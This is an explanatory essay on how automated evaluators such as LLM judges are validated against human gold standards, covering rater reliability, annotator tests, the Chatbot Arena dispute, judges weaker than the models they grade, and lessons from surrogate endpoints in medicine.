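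Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at over 0.6 with the average of the other four. The article being summarised explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, against about 6% expected by chance. The system that wrote the summary explained about 1%, which is what chance would produce. For the experts, the system explained 18% to 34%. This crowd panel would therefore be almost no use for ranking summarisation systems, despite its excellent reliability.

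The experts could still be wrong, because ratings can separate systems for a bad reason, such as length, and the judge separated them even more sharply than the experts did. The experts' reliability also comes partly from the procedure, since they rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second. Narayanan cites the agreement figures SummEval reports, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient for any number of raters. In the first round the experts had an alpha of 0.41, lower than the 0.49 of the crowdworkers, who rated once and anonymously. In the second round the experts' alpha rose to 0.71.

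Which panel a judge should match depends on what the ratings are for and on evidence that they measure it, so reliability alone can't settle the choice. A publisher worried about false statements might check which panel gives lower consistency ratings to summaries with planted errors. The judge and the panel should also answer the same question, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that researchers who tested judges on SummEval often changed it. The original raters saw five summaries at once and had a definition of fluency, whereas one study gave its judge no definition and another used its own definition and a three-point scale.

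### Human agreement as a yardstick

Since people disagree, researchers often compare an automated grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers professional work from 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's, which took over an hour per comparison on average, and OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5 to do the same job. The grader agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

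A gap of five points is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, where a preference for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional as 0.

A simplified calculation gives a rough estimate of the gap in accuracy. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a right answer, and errors are independent. If each expert is right with probability p, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 70.8% agreement implies that p is about 0.82. The grader's 65.7% agreement then implies that it is right about 74% of the time. Its error rate would be 26%, almost 1.5 times an expert's 18%. A grader that was always right would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, so a grader can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other.

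The average also depends on which models it includes. Both agreement rates were highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader agreed less well with experts about capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that it may favour output like its own. They also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them, and they don't regard it as a full substitute for experts.

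Human agreement varies widely with the task. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do professional work, applied GDPval's measure to pass/fail checks of objective facts, such as whether a computed value is within tolerance. People agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts, and the automated grader agreed with them on 96.2%. The paper correctly describes this as 96.4% of the human level, but the grader disagreed with a person about 19 times as often as another person did. Agreement was much lower in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which had experts and a judge score answers to business cases. The judge's score was within ten percentage points of a person's in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for two people. The judge is close to human agreement here, but that standard is easy to meet because two people differed by more than ten points over half the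 time.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how uncertain labels can make a machine look as good as a person. In MNLI, one of the datasets it uses, five people labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and agreement is reported as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with human majority |
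|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On the items with a clear answer, the judge does much worse than a person, and it contradicted all five people on 11% of these items. It looks slightly better than a person overall because of the items on which people were divided. Elangovan and colleagues give the extreme case of a labeller that picks at random. On yes/no items where two people disagree, a coin toss always matches one of them, so it agrees with each person half the time, while they never agree with each other.

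However, part of the contrast in the table comes from selecting unanimous items, which forces human agreement to 1.00 even though a sixth person would not have matched the other five every time. The columns are also not directly comparable, because a majority vote of five people is less noisy than one person's label. A fairer test would score the judge and a held-out person against the labels of the same remaining people.

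### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed such a test. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, check whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
2. Work out how often the judge was at least as good as the rater (ρ_judge), and how often the rater was at least as good as the judge (ρ_rater).
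3. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_rater − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people label an item "yes", "yes" and "no", and the judge answers "yes". If we leave out the third person and compare both that person's label and the judge's with the other two, the judge matches both and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. If we leave out the first person instead, the judge and the first person each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

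Calderon and colleagues set the allowance, ε, at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. With ε = 0.2, a judge that is at least as good as an expert on 70% of items can pass even if the expert is at least as good as the judge on 85%. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough for its price, and a team with more at stake should choose a smaller ε.

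On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, none of the six models passed on SummEval or on MT-Bench's comparisons of chatbots. Results also varied within a dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test compares the judge with one rater, but a gold standard is often an average of several. A judge that is as good as any single expert can still be worse than three experts together, because averaging removes some of their individual errors. Averaging three runs of the same judge wouldn't remove its biases. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the judge can serve as one member of a panel, but weaker evidence that it can replace the whole panel.

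*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a later version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The margin grows with human disagreement, so in simulations even a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

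### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Both tests assume that the raters are trying to measure the right thing and that nobody has interfered with the results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, the gold standard for most of the chatbot proxies, had been distorted. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

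Publishing the best of several scores turns random error into bias. As an experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which ran the site, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who could hide the lower score would still have benefited.

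The two sides disagree about the size of the bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary, and puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports LMArena. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high. The bias also shrinks as new votes arrive after release. Even so, 11 points is a lot at the top of the leaderboard, where the ten best models were within 15 points of one another in September 2026. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark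 the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on different amounts of Arena data. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. The paper had justified using Arena-Hard instead of human votes by citing its 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models and doesn't establish that voters would have noticed the same improvement.

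Ratings can also become outdated after models are retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes, most without an announcement. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a good multilingual model retired early would keep a rating based mainly on English questions.

Errors like these affect the validation of every proxy that is checked against the leaderboard. If private testing inflated a model's rating, a proxy that scored the model correctly would correlate less with the leaderboard. A proxy that overrated answers written in a confident style, as the voters do, would correlate more.

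### When the proxy is better than the gold standard

A judge can be more accurate than the people whose ratings it is meant to predict, especially if they are hurried or poorly qualified. Its correlation with their ratings can't show whether it is, because an observed correlation of 0.7 could come from a nearly perfect judge and a gold standard with a reliability of 0.5, or from a mediocre judge and a nearly perfect gold standard.

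Agreement among three sources is more informative. Suppose two raters correlate at 0.5 with each other, and the judge correlates at 0.7 with each of them. If all the errors are independent, the judge's correlation with true quality is √(0.7 × 0.7/0.5), or 0.99, while each rater's is √0.5, or 0.71, so the judge is much better than either rater. But a bias that the judge shares with both raters would also raise both 0.7 correlations. In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues report, adding the judge increased the panel's agreement, which they take as a sign that the judge was better than another rater from the same pool. They may well be right, but they acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the judge shares with people.

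Labels from outside the panel are stronger evidence. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains small photographs that already had established labels, and individual human raters matched those labels 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is limited support for using the test on essays, because it is much easier to check which of ten categories a photograph belongs to than to check the quality of an essay.

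Where no such labels exist, a team can ask better-qualified reviewers to settle the disagreements. Suppose a judge and the usual raters give pass/fail verdicts on 1,000 answers and disagree on 100. The reviewers, who aren't told who gave each verdict, agree with the judge 70 times and with the raters 30 times. If the reviewers are right, the judge makes 40 fewer errors than the raters per 1,000 answers. Answers that both got wrong don't affect this difference, so the reviewers need to read only the 100 disputed answers. To estimate the judge's total error rate, they would also have to check a sample of the 900 answers where the two agreed.

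## Models stronger than those the proxy was checked on

Even a careful comparison with a sound gold standard can only use existing models, but developers usually want to use the proxy on the next one. At the *capability frontier* (the strongest current models), a proxy can fail for three unrelated reasons. The relation between proxy and gold scores may change outside the range of the validation models. An LLM judge may have less knowledge than the models it grades. Even if neither happens, part of the lead of the model with the highest proxy score probably comes from the proxy's errors.

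### Extrapolating from weaker models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies extrapolation with a very simple proxy, an estimate of a model's benchmark score from its answers to 50 of the questions. The paper compares 11 methods of making this estimate on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. The simplest method draws 50 questions at random and uses the share the model gets right. Another fits a regression to older models whose full scores are available, then predicts a new model's full score from its 50 answers.

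When the new models came at random from the same pool as the older ones, the regression reduced the error by 37% on average. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the methods to the weakest half of the models and applied them to the top 30%.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Error, stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
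| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The errors are in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks. For stronger models, the regression's error was about three times that of the random sample it was supposed to improve on. GP-IRT, the best earlier method, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, lost its whole advantage.

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and the older models fail every hard one. These models differ only on the easy questions, so the regression predicts a model's full score as half its score on those and gives the hard ones no weight. If a new model correctly answers all the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, its true score is 80%, but the regression predicts 50%. A random sample of the questions would give about 80%. Adding more questions doesn't fix this kind of error in the regression,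 which is probably why it was still 11 points off with 200 questions.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) uses older models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. If the benchmark has N questions and the sample has n, then

estimate = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample)

The predictions come from a regression that uses the older models' results on each question to predict whether the new model will get it right. Suppose the new model answers 72% of its 50 questions correctly, and the predictions average 72% for those questions and 67% for the other 9,950. The sample was apparently about five points too easy, so the estimate is 67%. If the older models' results don't help predict the new model's, the correction shrinks towards zero and the estimate stays close to the sample score. AIPW therefore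 did better than random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, even for stronger models. But it reduced error by only 12.6% on average, and by 2.3% with 200 questions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the older ones by applying a formula like Cohen's kappa to their patterns of right and wrong answers. Nearly every method, including AIPW, was less accurate for dissimilar models. The exception was the plain random sample, which does not use other models.

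The split between the weakest half and the top 30% is a rather harsh test because it leaves out the models in between. A developer who has results for last month's best models doesn't have to extrapolate as far. BenchPress, for example, had a median error of about five points on new releases when given five scores from each. Still, anyone who uses a line fitted to older models to convert a judge's scores into expected human scores runs the same risk of extrapolation error.

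### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

If a judge's answers serve as the answer key, better models can get lower scores. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes/no questions (Proposition 1), assuming that every candidate model is right wherever the judge is right.

Let a be the judge's accuracy and b a candidate's. The candidate agrees with the judge on every question the judge gets right, which is a share a of the total. It also agrees on every question that both get wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. That share is 1 − b, so

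proxy score = a + (1 − b)

Once a candidate has correctly answered every question the judge got right, any further correct answer has to be on a question the judge got wrong, so the candidate loses a point on the proxy. If the judge is 80% accurate, candidates with true scores of 85%, 90% and 95% get proxy scores of 95%, 90% and 85%. A perfect model gets 80%, which is lower than the 100% a copy of the judge would get.

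With more than two options, a candidate and the judge can make different mistakes on the same question. If a share c of the candidate's mistakes match the judge's, the proxy score is a + c(1 − b). If c is above zero and the same for every candidate, the proxy still ranks them in exactly reverse order, but with smaller gaps between their scores. When c is one third, the three candidates score about 85%, 83% and 82%.

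Dorner and colleagues also graded the ten best models on MMLU against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right. The resulting ranking was very different from the correct one but not its reverse, because real models sometimes miss questions that a weaker judge gets right.

A judge like this can look excellent during validation. Suppose it is 80% accurate on yes/no questions and grades five invented models:

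| Model | Accuracy where the judge is right | Accuracy where the judge is wrong | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 62% | 70% |
| B | 85% | 35% | 75% | 81% |
| C | 97% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| D | 98% | 70% | 92% | 84% |
| E | 99% | 95% | 98% | 80% |

From A to C, most of the improvement is on questions the judge can answer, so the proxy score rises with the true score and their correlation is almost exactly 1. D and E have little left to gain on those questions. They improve by giving correct answers where the judge is mistaken, and their proxy scores fall. A team that validated the judge only on A, B and C would have no warning of this drop.

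### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024) makes a related argument about search engines in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. At TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, people decide which documents are relevant to each query, and these decisions form the answer key. A system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that is missing from the key, so no system can score higher than the key itself. If a language model wrote the key, that model's performance is the highest the evaluation can measure.

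The argument also applies when people write the answer key. Soboroff regards "superhuman" scores on such benchmarks as measurement error, unless the model is compared with people other than those who wrote the key, as in a standardised exam. He makes an exception for a model that has information the tested systems lack, such as human relevance judgments for the same queries.

The ceiling alone doesn't support his other prediction, that the next, better model will score below the old one. Model C in the table is more accurate than the judge and still correctly scores above A and B. The ceiling means that a perfect system will score below 100% if the key contains mistakes. Whether it also scores below a worse system depends on how many of those mistakes the worse system shares.

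*Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan, 2001) pooled the documents that the competing TREC systems had retrieved, labelled some of them relevant at random, and scored the systems against those labels. The resulting rankings correlated surprisingly well with the official ones, with a tau between 0.39 and 0.52 in five years of the competition, but they made the best systems look like the worst.

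Aslam and Savell (2003), in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*, explained why. A system does well on random labels if it retrieves the same documents as other systems, so the method measures popularity. When they ranked systems only by how much their results overlapped with everyone else's, tau with the random-label ranking was between 0.75 and 0.86. Popularity is a passable guide to relevance, because relevant documents tend to be found by more systems. In one year's competition, the average relevant document had been found by 11 systems and the average irrelevant one by three. But the best systems were finding relevant documents that the others had missed.

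This failure isn't inevitable. Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues (2010), in *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation*, repeated the experiment on 16 sets of TREC results. On one set, tau was 0.54 and the method ranked the best system 113th of 129, while on a genomics set with a tau of 0.56, it ranked the best system first. In most of the bad cases, people had intervened heavily in the best system's searches, which made its results unlike those of the other systems. A validation study should therefore report where the proxy ranks the gold standard's best few models, because the overall correlation can be nearly the same whether it ranks them first or nearly last.

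### Questions the judge can't answer

Most LLM judges assess an answer directly rather than comparing it with a key they wrote in advance. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can do this for questions they would get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six models. In one test, a judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the experts.

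| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The questions GPT-4o couldn't answer were presumably also harder to grade, but giving it an expert's answer restored most of the agreement, so missing knowledge was probably the main problem. The other four judges showed the same pattern. Without a reference, Phi-4 had a kappa of −0.08 on the questions it couldn't answer, which is no better than chance.

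*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using the judge's own answer as a reference because judges were accepting wrong solutions to math problems that they could solve. The results in the first column support this for such problems. In the second column, the judge's own answer is wrong, so it doesn't help and may encourage the judge to accept the same mistake.

The best way to help a weak judge is therefore to give it an expert's answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that even a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade better with expert references than GPT-4o could without them. Each finance question took about an hour to write, answer and check, but the same reference can then be used for every model. Experts may only need to confirm a model's answers instead of writing the references themselves. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa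 was 0.69 with experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after experts had confirmed them.

Confirming that the reference is correct is essential, because on those same questions kappa was 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference, lower than the 0.46 with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues also checked GPT-4's references for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

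A judge may also ignore a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often graded by their prior beliefs instead. That is arguably sensible when the reference is false, but on a question at the frontier, the correct reference may contradict a weak judge's beliefs, and the same habit would then make the judge reject correct answers.

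*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) shows how much references can matter for a ranking. Two judges ranked six systems that answer questions about perovskite solar cells:

| Judge | Tau with reference answers | Tau with source passages only | Tau with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

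Six systems make 15 pairs, so without help Opus put two pairs in the wrong order and Qwen put seven, about as many as random guessing would. The exact values of tau mean little with only six systems, but both judges did better with each increase in help.

With source passages, Opus estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. It rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the incorrect ones, and these errors nearly cancel when about a fifth of the answers are correct. If its error rates stayed the same for a system with a true accuracy of 80%, Opus would estimate about 55%. A judge with constant error rates can therefore be nearly unbiased on weak systems but far too harsh on a strong one.

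### Easier checking and better judges

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Running a program's tests takes much less skill than writing the program, and anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge weaker than the model can at most halve the number of gold labels needed, but they accept that neither this proof nor their other results cover such tasks.

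Checking may not be easy for long, open-ended work. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, the best judge scored 45.7% on finding faults in reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on the quality of the final report. Several leading models could spot badly structured tool calls fairly well but had much more trouble telling whether the evidence supported a claim. To check that, the judge has to read and understand the evidence, which is a large part of the agent's own job.

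Another reply is that judges improve along with the models they grade. The best evidence is probably *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which used strong models from one half-year to judge models from the next. For 16 newer models, judges that compared pairs of answers predicted benchmark scores better than judges that scored answers one at a time. The choice of judge among the three strongest older models made little difference. A judge can therefore be useful for models somewhat newer than itself, at least when it compares answers side by side. But half a year is a small gap, and a judge that predicts scores well on average may still rank the best models in the wrong order.

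Newer judges aren't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive MiniMax models as judges on three datasets and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Most were less consistent on a harder benchmark than on MT-Bench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent. This is encouraging, although a judge can consistently pick the wrong answer.

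Part of the difficulty in judging the strongest models is unrelated to the judge's ability. *GAUGE* (2026) compared judges' rankings of customer-service agents with the agents' verified task success. Spearman correlations over all the agents were between 0.84 and 0.94. But the judges Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked the 11 strongest agents, which were nearly equal, no better than the older Sonnet 4.5 did. The paper concludes that weak judges aren't the cause, and range restriction would produce this result with any judge. However, the two newer judges were only as good at the tasks as the strongest agents, so the test can't show how a clearly stronger judge would do.

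Judges that seem to outperform people may not be better than them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reexamined cases in which judges appeared to match or beat human raters. In a fairer comparison, where the human baseline matched the one used for the judge, people did better overall on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

### Why the top model on the proxy may not be the best

Even if the judge is as accurate on frontier models as on others and the correlation stays at 0.9, the model with the highest proxy score may not be the best, because a very high score usually reflects both high quality and a favourable error.

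Express each model's proxy and gold scores as standard deviations from the mean, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. For a model with proxy score z,

expected gold score = rz

spread around that value = √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.9, a model 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy is expected to be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on the gold standard, and the standard deviation around that prediction is 0.44. If gold scores have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of eight points, a model 2.5 standard deviations above the mean would score 80%. This model's expected gold score is 78%, with a 95% range from about 71% to 85%.

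Suppose the runner-up has a proxy score of 2.3. Its expected gold score is 2.07, only 0.18 below the leader's. The spread of the difference between the two gold scores is 0.44 × √2, or 0.62, so the runner-up has about a 39% chance of being the better model. If four models are tied at 2.3, the leader is still more likely than any one of them to be the best of the five, but its chance is only about 31%.

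This happens even when the proxy is equally accurate for every model, so a better check of the judge at the frontier wouldn't prevent it. It is worse when the correlation is lower or the leaders are closer together. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench (a software engineering test) and GPQA Diamond, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the scores. The top five models on SWE-bench spanned 1.3 points on that test but 9.1 points on GPQA, so first place on one test was weak evidence of first place on the other.

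The solution is to run the gold evaluation on several of the models that score highest on the proxy. At r = 0.9, a model half a standard deviation behind the leader on the proxy has about a 23% chance of being better on the gold standard. At a full standard deviation behind, the chance is about 7%. A team choosing one model from thirty could therefore have human raters evaluate every model within one standard deviation of the leader, usually only a handful.

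## Whether a gain on the proxy predicts a gain on the gold standard

A developer who has just altered a training recipe wants to know whether the alteration helped. A correlation across existing models doesn't answer that, even if all of them are versions of one product. Suppose a team releases five versions, one after another:

| Version | Proxy score | Gold score | Change in proxy | Change in gold |
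|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | | |
| 2 | 56 | 41 | +6 | +1 |
| 3 | 58 | 48 | +2 | +7 |
| 4 | 66 | 49 | +8 | +1 |
| 5 | 68 | 56 | +2 | +7 |

Proxy and gold scores correlate at 0.91 across the five versions, but the gains from one version to the next correlate at −0.96. Both scores rose with every release, which is enough to produce the 0.91, but the changes that raised the proxy score most raised the gold score least. If the team had kept only the changes that added at least five proxy points, it would have rejected the two that raised the gold score most.

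### Surrogate endpoints

Medical statisticians have studied this problem since the 1980s. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. Using a surrogate usually makes the trial shorter and cheaper. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials have a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

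*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that was approved because it suppressed ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, but later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

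Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, use a graph with two straight lines to show that even a perfect correlation doesn't prevent the paradox. An invented example with the same structure is a blood marker for which high readings are bad. Later organ damage is exactly twice the reading in untreated patients and exactly three times the reading in treated patients.

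| Group | Marker readings | Damage | Mean marker | Mean damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8, 10, 12 | 16, 20, 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Treated | 6, 8, 10 | 18, 24, 30 | 8 | 24 |

The correlation is exactly 1 in each group. The treatment lowers the marker by two points, which looks like a benefit, but raises the damage by four.

The two groups can differ like this when the surrogate combines things that aren't equally dangerous. Most bowel cancers are thought to start as growths called adenomas, and aspirin reduces the number of adenomas. But if only some adenomas can turn into cancer, a drug that mainly prevents the harmless ones could reduce adenomas with little effect on cancer. In a trial of another drug, finasteride, men who took it were less likely to get prostate cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade.

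LLM judges can have the same problem. Suppose a training change makes every answer more polished. The judge may still rank the answers within each version of the model as people do, while the polish raises all the new version's scores, including those of answers that got worse.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, list the four criteria he derived from this definition:

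1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect, so that patients with the same surrogate value have the same expected outcome whether or not they had the treatment.

The blood marker fails the fourth criterion because a reading of 8 means damage of 16 in an untreated patient and 24 in a treated one. If the criterion held, Baker and Kramer's two lines would coincide, and a lower average marker would always mean less damage.

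The criteria are hard to apply. The fourth requires researchers to show that no treatment effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate, but a statistically insignificant effect isn't proof of no effect. A trial in which the treatment changed neither measurement can't count in the surrogate's favour either, even though a good surrogate would show no change when a drug doesn't work. Molenberghs and colleagues add that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when both measurements are yes/no.

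### Individual-level and trial-level association

Molenberghs and colleagues recommend pooling many trials and measuring two associations separately. For patient j in trial i, let S be the surrogate, T the true outcome, and Z equal 1 if the patient had the treatment and 0 otherwise:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

The two μ terms are the averages without treatment, α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects in that trial, and the ε terms are how far the patient is from their group's average.

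*Individual-level association* is the squared correlation between the two ε terms. It is high if a patient whose surrogate is better than the group's average also tends to have a better outcome. *Trial-level association* is the correlation between α and β across trials. Researchers usually report its square, which is the share of the variation in β that α explains. The full version also uses μ_Si to predict β. Someone who wants to know whether a new treatment works needs the trial-level figure.

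In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) compare two surrogates in breast cancer. The first, pathological complete response, means that a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. The second, disease-free survival, is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.

| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
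| True outcome | Event-free survival | Overall survival |
| Individual level | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial-level R² | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 95% interval for R² | 0.00 to 0.25 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Trials | 12 | 8 |
| Patients | 11,955 | 21,480 |

Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse or death. But treatments that produced more complete responses did not predictably improve event-free survival. Disease-free survival predicts overall survival for individual patients, and a treatment's effect on the first predicts its effect on the second, at least for drugs given after surgery against HER2-positive cancer. Using it also saves a lot of time, because a fifth of patients have relapsed or died after about six years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

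Both trial-level figures are open to dispute. Critics of the result for complete response object that it rests on only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments. The 0.85 comes from 11 treatment comparisons and leaves out one outlying trial. As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response for accelerated approval but requires evidence on long-term outcomes before full approval.

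Buyse and colleagues give three reasons a surrogate can predict patients' outcomes but not treatment effects. A treatment may affect survival directly, for example through a toxic side effect that the surrogate doesn't capture. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival whatever treatment they get, much as generally able models do well on most tests. Doctors also react to the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs to patients without a complete response, those patients may catch up, erasing the difference between the original treatments. A software team does something similar when it adds human review to a version that scored badly.

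Trial-level association can also weaken over time. For advanced bowel cancer, the R² between effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.98 in ten early trials but 0.46 in a more recent analysis of 22 trials. Patients now have more effective drugs available after their cancer progresses, so a delay in progression is a weaker predictor of how long they will live.

A surrogate that works for one kind of treatment may not work for another. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Combined hormone replacement therapy also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events.

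### Applying the test to AI systems

For an AI system, the treatment is a change such as a new prompt, a different training mixture or a replacement model. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyzes this case for companies that test changes on users. The gold standard is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. A team that has run both the proxy evaluation and an A/B test on many past changes can estimate how the effects measured by each are related, then decide which future changes to release without an A/B test.

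The *surrogate threshold effect*, a term from medical statistics, is the smallest gain on the surrogate from which one can predict a gain in the true outcome with a chosen level of confidence. Schultzberg's example is a customer-support agent. The proxy is the share of test replies that resolve the problem correctly, and the gold standard is the share of real customers whose problem is solved without a human agent or a second request within a week. Write x for the measured gain on the proxy. If the effects follow a joint normal distribution,

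predicted gold gain = μ_Y + b(x − μ_S)

where μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the proxy and the gold standard, and b is the slope between them, reduced to allow for noise in x. In the example μ_S is 0.5 points, μ_Y is 0.05 and b is 0.093. The true gain varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22.

| Gain on the proxy | Predicted gold gain | Chance of no gain or a loss |
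|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 4% |

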